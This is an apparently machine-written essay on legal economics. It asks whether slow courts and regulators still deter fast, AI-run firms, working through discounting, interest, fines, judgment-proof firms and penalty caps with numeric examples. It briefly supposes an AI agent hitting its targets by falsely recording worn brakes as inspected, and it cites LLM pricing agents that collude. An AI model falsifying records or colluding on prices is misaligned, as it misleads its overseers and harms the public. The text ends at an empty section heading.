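# Does Slow Law Still Deter Fast Organizations?

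## The deterrence argument and the speed gap

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect a sanction for it. It is the usual answer to the old complaint that courts act too late. The argument is that a firm that expects to pay for a harm will avoid causing it, so the prospect of a judgment has its useful effect before anyone files suit, even if the judgment itself would take years. Suppose a company that rents out electric scooters must decide whether to replace worn brakes. Its managers know that injured riders sue and that juries award damages, so they buy new brakes, the riders stay unhurt, and a lawsuit that would have taken three years is never filed. On this account, the court's slowness matters little because the managers acted on what they expected the court to do.

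For most of its history, the deterrence argument concerned organizations that acted no faster than meetings and letters allowed. Software can now set a price, place an order or send a scooter back onto the street in under a second, and some firms let it do so without human approval. The speed gap is the difference between the time an organization needs to act and the time law needs to respond. If deterrence works as its defenders hold, the gap is mostly harmless, because the firm considers the legal consequences before it acts. If deterrence works only under certain conditions, how harmful the gap is depends largely on how often fast organizations meet them.

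### What deterrence leaves out

Law also serves purposes other than deterrence, and delay affects them differently. One is to stop an act that is under way. A court does this by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The speed gap plainly undermines this purpose, because an injunction cannot stop an act that has already ended.

Courts also compensate victims. A late payment with interest can still make a victim whole if the wrongdoer still has the money and the victim can afford to wait, but often one of these conditions fails. The European Commission warned in its *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026), a yearly comparison of national justice systems, that long delays can leave people without a suitable remedy or with serious losses they can no longer recover.

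Other people obey the law without thinking about punishment. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at night is following a rule and gives little thought to the odds of a fine. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this point to object to theories that reduce law to predictions about courts. He argued that such theories miss the outlook of officials and citizens who think they ought to obey, and undervalue how people use law to plan their lives outside court. Court delays do little harm here, because a norm can guide such people as soon as they learn of it.

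The deterrence argument covers only acts that someone would commit if not for the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction times the probability of suffering it, discounted for delay. This makes the argument hard to test. Harms that firms avoided don't appear in court records, so those records alone cannot show how many harms the fear of liability prevented.

### Law as a forecast

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court and later a US Supreme Court justice, gave an early statement of the idea in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. He described the lawyer's business as prediction. Clients pay for advice, he argued, because courts command the force of the state and people want to know when they risk facing it. On this view, a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by the judgment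 of a court.

To keep this forecast separate from morals, Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for the ethical rules his neighbours believe in, but he does care about his money and his liberty, so he wants to know what the Massachusetts or English courts are likely to do in fact. Holmes did not recommend this outlook; he thought that the practice of law tends to make good citizens. He used the bad man to isolate the part of law that works on someone without a conscience. That part also matters most for a firm that weighs only profit, and perhaps for software that pursues whatever target its owner gave it.

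Holmes's definition of law doesn't mention when the court will rule. His bad man consults a lawyer before he acts, and the lawyer predicts what a court will do. If a verdict is probable, the lawyer can predict it as well when the court needs three years to reach it as when it needs three weeks. This is the deterrence argument in outline, although Holmes was trying to say what law is and offered no evidence on how well such predictions restrain anybody.

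Holmes also recognized that expecting to pay for an act may not stop someone from doing it. He asked what difference a bad man would see between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act. He compared the mill acts, statutes that let a mill owner flood a neighbour's land in return for payment, with the wrongful taking of property that the taker cannot give back. In both cases the taker pays only the fair value set by a jury. Contracts work the same way. Holmes cited the English judge Edward Coke, who objected to forcing a man to grant a lease he had promised, because the man had meant to keep the choice between granting the lease and paying damages. Liability of this kind sets a price on the harmful act, and a firm to which the act is worth more than that price will pay and go ahead, even if the court acts promptly. Holmes treated injunctions, which a court can enforce by jailing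 the defendant until he obeys, as an exception on which he did not want to build a theory.

Later readers have doubted how much of this Holmes meant. *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (Luban, 1997) argued that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions and commit fallacies. The deterrence argument needs only the modest claim that a court can affect conduct before it hears a case, if the person who receives the forecast cares about the outcome.

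Holmes's lawyer also needs reports of past decisions to make a forecast. Holmes thought the reports of a single generation restate nearly all of a jurisdiction's law, but no reports may exist for a new kind of conduct. A slow court then delays both one firm's payment and the decision from which the next firm would have learned what to expect.

### How long law takes

Enforcement time has two parts. Detection lag runs from the act until an enforcer or victim learns of it, and procedure lag runs from then until the wrongdoer pays or serves the sanction. Inspectors and better records shorten detection lag, while more judges or earlier settlements shorten procedure lag. A firm that expects a long detection lag can also expect a lower chance of ever paying, because the wrong may never be discovered or the limitation period, the deadline for bringing a claim, may run out first. Procedure lag mostly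 postpones a payment that is already likely.

Official statistics measure time only from the opening of a case, so they capture part of procedure lag and none of detection lag. In American federal trial courts, the median civil case that went to trial in the year to 30 June 2026 did so 33.7 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. That figure has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022. Of civil cases, 26.2% were over three years old. At the median pace, a suit filed in January 2024 over a new product would reach trial around the end of October 2026, before any appeal.

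Trials are rare, however, and the median civil case of any kind ended after 6.9 months. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* shows that only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases closed in the year to 30 September 2025, about 0.4%, ended at trial. About 52,000 ended without any court action, at a median of 5.1 months. Many of the cases that ended before trial were presumably settlements, in which both sides acted on a forecast of the verdict, much as Holmes would have expected. Others were dismissals, and the figures do not separate the two.

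The medians also vary considerably among districts. The Northern District of Florida closed 148,428 cases that year at a median of 47.7 months, which helped raise the national median for all cases to 15.6 months. Among districts with at least ten trials, the median time to trial ranged from 17.1 months in the Southern District of Florida to 62.0 months in Nevada.

European competition cases give a fuller view of procedure lag, because the European Commission tracks the time from the first formal investigative measure to the national authority's final decision. Eight member states reported an average below 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months; the others took longer or reported no figure. A firm can then challenge the decision in court, and in five member states the first round of court review alone averaged more than 1,000 days in 2024. Many countries have fewer than five court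 cases a year, so these averages rest on small numbers. Slow courts do not always go with slow authorities, since three of the states that have trouble with court review are among the quickest at the earlier stage.

Regulators can speed up, at least in some cases. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported ten enforcement operations between July 2024 and March 2026 that reached a public outcome in 16 months or less. Investigations it closed in 2023/24 had taken an average of 42 months. But the law firm HSF Kramer pointed out that almost 60% of the open regulatory investigations had been in the investigation stage for more than 24 months.

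Single cases can take far longer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported $17.9 billion in monetary penalties for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Most of that came from the final judgment in a case the SEC had brought in 2009 over a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Without that judgment, the total was $2.7 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026).

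Faster procedure will not close the speed gap, because 16 months and 42 months are both far longer than the second a machine takes to act. But machines have barely widened the gap. A firm whose managers took a week over each decision already faced a gap of nearly 33.7 months, and deciding in a second adds only a week. The larger change is in the number of acts that fit inside the gap, which rises from about 146 at one act a week to nearly 89 million at one a second. Whether the extra acts weaken deterrence depends on whether liability rises with each of them and whether the firm could pay the total.

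### Agents, principals and policies

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, trading or running software, with little human direction. An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI agents make most of the everyday decisions, though it may still have human owners, directors and lawyers. A principal is the person or firm an agent acts for, and it may be legally responsible for what the agent does. The term comes from the law of agency, which also covers when an employer must pay for what an employee did at work. If the scooter company lets an AI agent manage its fleet, the company is the principal, and an injured rider will probably sue it, even if the rider also has a claim against the software's maker. The principal matters for deterrence because it has assets that a court can reach and, usually, people who will listen to a lawyer's forecast.

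Those people rarely choose single acts. Suppose the agent decides 20,000 times a day whether a scooter should go out again. No manager looks at these decisions or could weigh the risk of a lawsuit in the half second each one takes. But people chose to use the agent, decided how much brake wear sends a scooter to the workshop, set the repair budget and decided whether to keep a log. Standing choices like these are the organization's policies, and in most firms people still make them over weeks or months, so an organization can act a million times faster than it chooses its policies.

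Deterrence only has to influence a firm's policies, not each decision made under them. If managers set a limit on brake wear in March because they fear lawsuits, that limit governs every decision the agent makes in July, however quickly it makes them. Speed can even help deterrence, because a firm that learns of a costly verdict can change one setting and alter its conduct everywhere the same afternoon, while a firm with 500 mechanics would have to retrain them.

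The argument is weakest for acts that no policy foresaw. Suppose an agent starts to meet its targets by recording worn brakes as inspected, something its managers never imagined. The expected sanction could have influenced only their general decision about how much freedom and supervision to give the agent, and managers can weigh that only roughly. The difference between the two speeds also shrinks when an organization lets AI agents set policy. In an AI-run organization whose agents rewrite their own limits every hour, there may be no point at which a human compares the cost of care with the cost of a judgment. Deterrence would then depend on whether the agents make that comparison.

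### The main replies

Critics of the deterrence argument can accept that firms plan ahead and still object on three grounds. The first is that some harms are irreversible. A court can award compensation for a death but cannot undo it, so if deterrence fails even once to prevent such a harm, the loss is permanent.

Another objection is that a firm that expects to be bankrupt or dissolved before the sanction arrives has little reason to take it into account. This loss of deterrence is known as the last-period problem.

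Finally, sanctions may not deter some actors at all. Holmes's bad man had money a court could take and a body it could imprison. An AI agent may have neither, and if it has no principal with something to lose, even an accurate prediction of what the court will do may not change its conduct.

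## The economic model in which delay does not matter

Holmes's bad man asks a lawyer what the courts are likely to do to him, but Holmes never set out how the bad man should weigh the answer against the profit from the act. Becker (1974) did so about seventy years later in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the average worth of the act to him, weighted by the chances of getting caught and getting away. Becker held that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He added that the theory does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation", so it can cover firms whose managers rely on rough estimates that take weeks to make.

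Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here Y is the offender's income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. A rise in p or f makes the offence less attractive. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a larger punishment than to a higher chance of conviction, and someone who enjoys risk does the opposite. A risk-neutral person responds only to the average punishment, p × f.

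Becker took estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States to suggest that criminals tend to enjoy risk, because the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. Economists usually treat companies as risk-neutral. Shapira and Zingales do so in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a study of the chemical company DuPont's decades of toxic pollution, because shareholders who spread their money over many companies typically decide by expected value.

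The date of the punishment appears nowhere in Becker's formula. A firm, however, counts a payment due in five years as smaller than the same payment today, because it can invest the money in the meantime. With that adjustment, a sanction deters a risk-neutral firm when

p × F / (1 + r)^T > g

where g is the firm's gain from the act, p the probability of the sanction, F its size, r the discount rate and T the delay in years from the act to the payment. The left side is the expected sanction, and T covers both detection lag and procedure lag.

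### How much delay deterrence can survive

Suppose a company can gain $10 million by skipping safety tests on a new product. Its lawyers estimate a 50% chance of a successful lawsuit and damages of $30 million, and its discount rate is 10%. If the company had to pay at once, the expected sanction would be $15 million and it would run the tests. A three-year delay reduces the present value of that sanction to $11.3 million, and the company still runs them. A five-year delay reduces it to $9.3 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. The threshold is about 4.25 years.

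The tipping point is a delay of ln(pF/g) / ln(1 + r) years, so it depends only on the discount rate and the ratio of the undiscounted expected sanction to the gain, which is 1.5 in this example. If the damages were $60 million, skipping the tests would be worthwhile only if the delay exceeded about 11.5 years.

If a victim sued on the day of the harm and collected after 33.7 months, the median wait for a federal civil trial, the expected sanction would be worth about $11.5 million, and the company would still test. If victims first needed two years to find out what had harmed them, the sanction would be worth $9.5 million, and the company would not test. In this example, the wait for trial alone reduces the value of the expected sanction by about a quarter, but skipping the test becomes profitable only when the detection lag is added.

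The tipping point depends heavily on the 10% discount rate. At 4% it would be more than ten years away, and at 20% only 2.2 years. The right rate is also open to dispute. Shapira and Zingales discounted DuPont's profits at a rate that included a premium for risk, but they discounted its legal sanctions at the lower rate on US Treasury bills, because they assumed that the size of sanctions does not rise and fall with the economy. They conceded that jurors tend to consider a defendant's ability to pay when they set punitive damages (damages meant to punish), which would tie sanctions to the economy and justify a higher rate. A firm short of cash may discount at the rate a lender would charge it, however high, so even a short delay can make a harmful act profitable.

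Delay reduces the expected sanction just as a lower probability would. At a 10% discount rate, waiting 4.25 years has the same effect as cutting the chance of a successful suit from one half to one third. Lawmakers could therefore make up for slow courts with larger sanctions. To offset a ten-year delay, the company in the example would have to owe about $78 million instead of $30 million. Becker similarly showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can save on police and courts by convicting few people and punishing them heavily.

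This remedy has limits. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too severe. Shapira and Zingales argue that a larger sanction also gives a firm more reason to hide the evidence. Juries rarely set punitive damages at the level deterrence would require, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

### Interest on late judgments

A court can cancel the effect of delay more directly by adding prejudgment interest, which is interest on damages from the time a claim arises until the final judgment. If the award grows at a yearly rate i, the expected sanction becomes p × F × (1 + i)^T / (1 + r)^T, and when i equals r the two growth factors cancel. In the example, a $30 million award with 10% interest grows to about $45 million after 4.25 years and $78 million after ten. On the day the company decides about the tests, both sums are worth $30 million to it, so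 it would run the tests whether the court needed two months or twenty years.

Interest also removes the profit from stalling. A defendant can stall by asking for time to investigate, filing motions and appealing, and without interest it earns a return on the victim's money for every month it gains. If interest ran only from the day the victim sued, it would offset the procedure lag but not the detection lag.

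American rules fall well short of this ideal. According to Shapira and Zingales, most state legislatures cap the interest rate, and most state courts are reluctant to use their discretion to improve deterrence. The Ohio law that applied to trials against DuPont required plaintiffs seeking interest to show that they had wanted to settle all along and that the defendant had never considered it, though a defendant can always claim to have considered it. Plaintiffs' lawyers seldom contest this, since they gain more by proving liability and raising the damages. Most courts also award simple interest, which accrues only on the original sum, whereas commercial lenders charge compound interest, which also accrues on past interest.

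Each shortfall brings back a tipping point. The table applies several rules to the same company, which still discounts at 10% and gains $10 million by skipping the tests.

| Yearly interest on the award | Delay after which the company skips the tests |
|---|---|
| None | about 4.25 years |
| 5%, simple | about 7.7 years |
| 5%, compound | about 8.7 years |
| 10%, simple | about 13 years |
| 10%, compound | never |

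Even poor interest rules work reasonably well for several years, so they may be good enough for a typical American lawsuit, but they fail over very long delays. After 33 years, about the time DuPont took to start paying its largest settlements, an award with 10% simple interest, discounted to the day of the act, would be worth less than a fifth of its original value.

Shapira and Zingales propose that courts award interest more readily, compound it, and consider setting the rate at what the company pays to borrow. A victim who waits for an award is in effect lending to the company and may find that it cannot pay. Banks can write limits on dividends into their loans, but people injured by a company have no such contract, so Shapira and Zingales suggest that the rate could go even higher, or that judges could restrict dividends and share buybacks before ruling on liability.

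Prejudgment interest exists to compensate victims, so it usually applies to damages and not to fines. A regulator that takes six years to impose a fine usually collects the same number of dollars as one that takes six months, so the delay makes the fine cheaper for the offender.

### When the number of acts drops out

An organization's speed affects the formula through the number of acts it commits. Suppose a trading program sends 2,000 orders a second. Each order breaks a market rule, gains the program's owner a tenth of a cent and costs other traders three tenths of a cent. In a 6.5-hour trading day, the program sends 46.8 million orders, which gain the owner $46,800 and cost other traders $140,400. If the owner has an even chance of having to pay for that harm, the day's orders add $70,200 to the expected sanction before discounting, which is 1.5 times the gain.

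At two orders a second, both sums would be a thousand times smaller, but their ratio would still be 1.5. With N acts, the owner compares N × p × F / (1 + r)^T with N × g, where F and g are now the sanction and the gain for a single act. N cancels. The tipping point is 4.25 years, the same as for the company with the untested product.

As with the scooter company's limit on brake wear, the expected sanction only has to influence the choice of the program. Someone at the trading firm made that choice over several months, so nobody has to do this calculation 2,000 times a second.

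However, liability does not always rise in proportion to harm. A trader who loses three tenths of a cent will not sue, so a million such losses may produce no claim unless a regulator steps in or a lawyer combines them into a class action (one suit on behalf of many victims). The chance of detection can also rise or fall with volume, because more orders leave more traces, but harm spread over many victims may attract less notice than one large theft.

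The owner may also have misjudged the harm per order. The proportional error is the same at either speed, but the fast program does more harm before the error is corrected. If the first complaint arrives after a month, the slow program has sent about a million orders and the fast one about a billion.

### Fixed fines and fines that grow

Speed matters far more when the sanction is a fixed sum. Suppose the trading firm faces a single fine of $30 million however many orders it sends, again with a probability of 0.5 but now with no delay. The fine deters the firm only if it expects to gain less than $15 million. The program would need more than 1,200 years to gain that much at two orders a second, but about 320 trading days, or some 15 months, at 2,000 a second. Once the owner has decided to break the rule, sending more orders does not increase the fine.

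Economists have worked out the same contrast for cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Harrington's *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (2005) models a cartel that sets its prices over time while trying to avoid suspicion. Because sudden price rises are the most likely to expose it, the cartel raises its price gradually to a long-run level. If caught, its members pay a fixed fine plus damages that grow with the overcharge and with how long it lasted.

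Harrington found that a cartel's long-run price falls when detection becomes more likely or when courts multiply damages by a larger number. American courts, for example, award cartel victims three times their loss. The size of a fixed fine does not affect the long-run price. If fixed fines are the only penalty, the cartel ends up charging what it would charge with no antitrust law.

While a cartel is still raising its price, a larger fine gives it a reason to do so more slowly, because each increase raises the risk of detection. Once the price has settled, charging less would not reduce the fine, so the fine gives the cartel no reason to lower its price. Damages do give it a reason, because it owes less when the overcharge is smaller.

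In Harrington's model, the cartel charges more when courts measure the overcharge from a lower, more competitive benchmark price, even though this rule looks harsher. This is probably because damages equal the overcharge multiplied by the quantity sold. A lower benchmark increases the damages on every unit, which gives the cartel a reason to raise its price and sell fewer units.

Harrington's result is about how high a cartel sets its price. A large enough fixed fine could still stop firms from forming one, as the basic formula implies. Harrington noted in a companion article that the analysis also left aside whether members would stay loyal to each other. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, borrowed the idea of accumulating damages for a small experiment with AI agents built on one language model, and the damages brought prices close to the competitive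 level.

Lawmakers can also tie a fine to the size of the firm. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products. If a provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, the European Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (total sales) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

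The difference between a fixed fine and a percentage fine widens as a firm grows. For a firm with $1 billion in yearly revenue, a fixed fine of $15 million is 1.5% of revenue. If the firm grows to $47 billion a year, the same fine is 0.03% of revenue, or about three hours of sales. A fine of 3% of revenue rises from $30 million to $1.41 billion.

Delay can increase the maximum fine for a growing firm. In EU competition cases, the limit on a fine depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If the Commission reads Article 101 of the AI Act in the same way, a firm that broke the rules at $1 billion in sales and received its decision at $47 billion would face a ceiling 47 times as high. A firm whose sales shrank before the decision would face a lower one.

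The 3% is a ceiling, though, and it is based on sales rather than harm. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the fine, so a worse breach can bring a larger fine up to that limit. Beyond the limit, further harm adds nothing to the fine, and a provider whose model acts millions of times a day is in the same position as the trading firm, with a larger figure in place of the $30 million.

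### Paying early through investors, lenders and insurers

A judgment that is years away can lower a firm's share price now, because the price depends on what investors expect the firm to earn. If investors learn that the company with the untested product has an even chance of paying $30 million in five years, the total value of its shares should soon fall by about $9.3 million. Shareholders, including managers who own shares, bear that loss at once.

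But the $9.3 million is the expected sanction after discounting for delay. Investors lower the share price early, but only by that amount, and the company has still gained $10 million from skipping the tests. Its shares are therefore worth $0.7 million more in total than if it had run them. Early pricing cannot make a sanction deter the firm as a whole if the sanction is too distant to do so already. It can help deter people inside the firm who do not expect to be there when the payment falls due.

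A bank has reason to ask a company about lawsuits because a large judgment could leave its loan unpaid. It can charge a higher rate, lend for a shorter period or insist that the company first fix the fault that could lead to a lawsuit. The bank has less reason to care if its loan is secured on the company's buildings or equipment, because it usually collects from those assets before people who have won lawsuits do.

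Liability insurers come closest to charging a firm early for its conduct. The scooter company pays a premium every year, and an insurer that finds worn brakes in the company's maintenance records can raise the premium at the next renewal, long before an injured rider's case reaches trial. Some policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, no matter when the victim sues, so the insurer must estimate the future cost of today's brakes when it sets the premium. Other policies cover only claims made during the year, so the premium responds to the conduct later.

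Insurance can also weaken deterrence. A company that pays the same premium whether or not it replaces worn brakes has little financial reason to replace them. Insurers respond with inspections, exclusions and deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of each loss. They have more trouble with new kinds of conduct because they have no record of past claims.

None of these outsiders can charge for a liability they don't suspect, so they can make up for procedure lag but do much less about detection lag. Shapira and Zingales found that large chemical companies can keep what they know about their products to themselves for decades. They conclude that the threat of a damaged reputation works when harms are immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when they are delayed, dispersed and uncertain. The same is probably true of loan and insurance prices.

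### Managers who leave before the bill comes

The formula treats a firm as one decision-maker with one discount rate, but the people who make a firm's decisions change jobs. Suppose the manager who skips the safety tests receives 1% of the $10 million gain as a bonus this year and plans to leave in three years. The damages fall due in year five. She expects to bear almost none of the sanction, however large it is. Adding interest does not deter her, because someone else will pay it. A firm can therefore commit an act that would, on balance, lose its shareholders money.

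DuPont's history fits part of this pattern. Shapira and Zingales report that by the time news of the pollution began to surface, the people involved in the 1980s decisions had died, retired or come through unscathed, without a mention in the press coverage.

Companies can lengthen a manager's horizon by holding back part of her bonus for several years, reserving the right to reclaim it, or paying her in shares that she cannot sell until some time after she leaves. If investors learn of the liability in year two, her shares lose value before she goes. But shares only give her the same interests as the shareholders. Most of DuPont's directors in 1984 had pay linked to the company's earnings, and Shapira and Zingales argue that continued pollution may well have been the choice that maximized shareholder value.

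Earlier detection also means that penalties arrive while more of the people responsible are still in their careers. Shapira and Zingales propose rewarding employees who expose pollution, on the model of the US False Claims Act, which lets a person who knows of fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A manager who will be gone in three years has more to fear from a colleague who might report her next month than from a court that might rule in ten years. The rewards would have to outweigh the harm that whistleblowers suffer for reporting, which is especially severe where one company is the main employer in town.

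Corporate law offers one answer, because it judges directors on how they behave at the time, regardless of when the harm comes to court. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, directors and officers must set up a system to monitor whether the company obeys the law, and must respond to the warnings it produces. If they fail, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. This gives people at the top a reason to ask about damaging facts, which tend to stay low in the hierarchy of large organizations. DuPont's chief executive, for example, apparently did not know the most damaging facts about the pollution while it was going on.

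For years almost no suit of this kind survived its opening stage. Delaware's courts have since become more receptive, according to Shapira and Zingales. After the Boeing 737 Max crashes, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents about how the company handled air safety. Courts have also ruled that, where a risk is central to the business, missing records can count against directors early in the case. Law firms now advise boards to put such risks on the agenda and keep careful records of the discussion. A director who will retire in three years therefore has to account for this year's meetings.

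The duty falls on directors and senior officers, so it affects the manager who skipped the tests only if they ask about her work. Enforcement is also uncertain. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that, even under the newer decisions, a suit against DuPont's directors would have succeeded. In 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed shareholders' right to see company records, which makes it harder to prove that a board failed to look.

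## Irreversible harm, limited assets and last periods

The permanence of a harm does not by itself stop slow law from deterring it, because the condition for deterring a firm, p × F / (1 + r)^T > g, has no term for whether anyone can repair the harm. But a judgment that follows a permanent harm does come too late for correction, which means stopping a harm, reversing it or making up the victim's loss. A court cannot, for example, bring back a rider who died because the brakes failed.

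The condition does require a sanction that the firm could pay and someone able to make it pay. Deterrence therefore weakens if a harm far exceeds the firm's means or leaves no working court. Only some permanent harms do either.

Suppose new brakes would cost the scooter company $900,000 and remove a one-in-ten chance of killing a rider. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, according to the host of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. If a court were certain to award that sum for a death, the expected sanction would be $1 million and the company would buy the brakes. Liability can deter this irreversible harm because a mid-sized company can pay $10 million. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said that American awards for a death tend to be a little lower, largely because they leave out what the victim's life was worth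 to the victim. If the award were $8 million, the expected sanction would be $800,000 and the company would keep the old brakes. A faster court would not change that, because the problem is the damages rule.

The loss of a species raises a different problem. Suppose a mining company can earn $4 million by draining the only spring where a kind of snail lives. The snail has no heirs to sue and no market price, so without a special law the company pays nothing. A legislature can solve both problems by letting an agency impose a fine. If the fine is $20 million and the company expects a 50% chance of paying it, the expected sanction is $10 million, so draining the spring is not worthwhile. Nobody has to work out what the snail is worth, because the fine only has to exceed $8 million, the gain divided by the probability.

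Catastrophes are harder to deter through liability. Weil describes some harms as practically non-compensable: human extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from functioning, and losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. He believes liability policies top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt, and the victims' families would recover very little.

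Even so, a firm worth $300 million would not knowingly cause a $10 billion disaster to earn $10 million, because it would probably lose everything it owned. It behaves worse when the disaster is only possible. Suppose a $2 million precaution would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of that disaster. The precaution is well worth taking, because it avoids $10 million of harm on average. But the firm can lose only $300 million, so its own average loss is $300,000, and it skips the precaution.

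Extinction would remove even the $300,000, because nobody would be left to sue. Weil imagined a company with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, at $10 million each, the gamble has an average loss of $80 billion and an average gain of $50 billion. The company's owners would die too, so they have some reason to be careful, but far less than the world as a whole does.

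### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the sanction the law would impose. J. S. Summers modelled this problem in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), assuming that injurers are risk-neutral and cannot buy liability insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, allowed for insurance and for injurers who dislike risk. His central point is that someone with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat liability of $30,000.

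Firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such firms also take too little care once they have started.

How far a firm with limited assets falls short of proper care depends on the liability rule. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would do $100 million of harm, and a $4 million safety system would halve that chance. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, even if it was careful. The system then cuts the firm's risk of losing its assets by five percentage points, which is worth $4 million only to a firm with at least $80 million. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Installing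 the system removes the whole 10% risk of liability, so any firm with more than $40 million will install it. (Both figures ignore the small reduction in the firm's assets from buying the system.) Shavell proved more generally that, under negligence, firms start to take proper care at a level of assets below the harm they might do, and below the level needed under strict liability.

The negligence rule works only if a court can say what proper care was. Weil thinks courts usually cannot do this for advanced AI. An injured person would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and even the laboratories do not know how to build safe systems. He therefore prefers strict liability, which gives a firm with few assets less incentive to take care than negligence does but does not require the court to decide what proper care was.

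Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating insolvent defendants from those who are never caught, two groups that lawyers often treat as one. The distinction matters in the formula because a larger F can offset the lower p of a defendant who may never be caught, but raising F beyond what a defendant can pay has no effect.

The same firm can face both problems. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), an article on how to punish corporations, calls the result a "deterrence trap". If a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and had an 8% chance of being caught, the fine needed to deter it would be $12.5 million, more than it has. No fine can deter it if the chance is below 10%. Coffee thought such cases realistic because firms can hide many of their crimes. A consumer of a toxic product may never learn of the danger, and few illegal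 dumps contain evidence of who used them.

Letting a company pay a fine by instalments hardly raises the limit on what it can pay. Coffee observed that banks will hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company, and deferring the fine reduces its present value. If the company in his example had to pay five years after the crime and discounted the fine at 10% a year, the chance of catching it would have to exceed 16% for the fine to deter it.

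Remedies for delay also fail when a company's assets are limited. To offset a ten-year wait, the liability of the company with the untested product would have to rise from $30 million to about $78 million. If the company has only $50 million, an even chance of losing all of it in ten years is an expected loss of $9.6 million in today's money, which is less than the $10 million it gains by skipping the tests. Prejudgment interest fails for the same reason, unless the company's assets grow along with the debt.

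Some of the firms now selling AI services fit this description. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic judgment-proof problem, since early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. A statute can also cap penalties at an amount that is small for a rich firm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Under that cap, a developer worth billions risks no larger a penalty than a firm with $1 million in the bank.

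### How fast a firm reaches its ceiling

The number of acts drops out of the formula only while liability rises with harm, and a cap on payment stops that rise. Suppose each act earns a firm $1 and does $3 of harm, and the firm has an even chance of having to pay. The firm owns $300 million and pays out its earnings to its owners as they come in, so a court could collect at most $300 million. This example leaves out delay for now.

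At first, each act adds $1.50 to the expected sanction and $1 to the owners' income, so the firm loses by breaking the rule. After 100 million acts, it owes $300 million, and the expected sanction stays at $150 million however much more harm it does, while the income keeps growing.

| Acts | Time at 1,000 a second | Paid to the owners | Harm to others | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | about 14 hours | $50 million | $150 million | $75 million |
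| 100 million | about 28 hours | $100 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| 150 million | about 42 hours | $150 million | $450 million | $150 million |
| 300 million | about 83 hours | $300 million | $900 million | $150 million |

Breaking the rule becomes profitable after 150 million acts. A firm that acts 1,000 times a second reaches that number in about 42 hours, while a firm that acts once a minute would need about 285 years. Although the two firms have the same assets and face the same law, it deters only the slower one.

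The owners' choice of policy depends only on whether the program can run for two days before anybody stops it. If an authority could shut it down within 24 hours, the owners would have received $86 million against an expected sanction of $130 million, so they would not start. Fast correction supports deterrence by keeping the firm's debt within what it can pay. But the authority has to notice the harm first, so the detection lag also has to fit within the 42 hours.

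Delay in collecting makes the problem slightly worse. If payment comes 33.7 months later, the median wait for a federal civil trial, and the firm discounts at 10% a year, the 42 hours fall to about 32.

The restrictions on dividends that Shapira and Zingales suggest would delay the point at which breaking the rule becomes profitable by only about two days in this example. If the firm retained everything it earned, or if a court could recover every payment to the owners, the owners would risk the $300 million plus all the income. Breaking the rule would then become profitable after 300 million acts, which takes about 83 hours.

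The arithmetic uses the same harm for every act and a one-half chance of a lawsuit, however large the damage grows. In practice, a lawsuit would probably become more likely if a firm did $450 million of harm in two days. At a probability of 0.9, the point comes after 270 million acts, or 75 hours. If a lawsuit were certain, it would come after 300 million acts.

### Actors near their end

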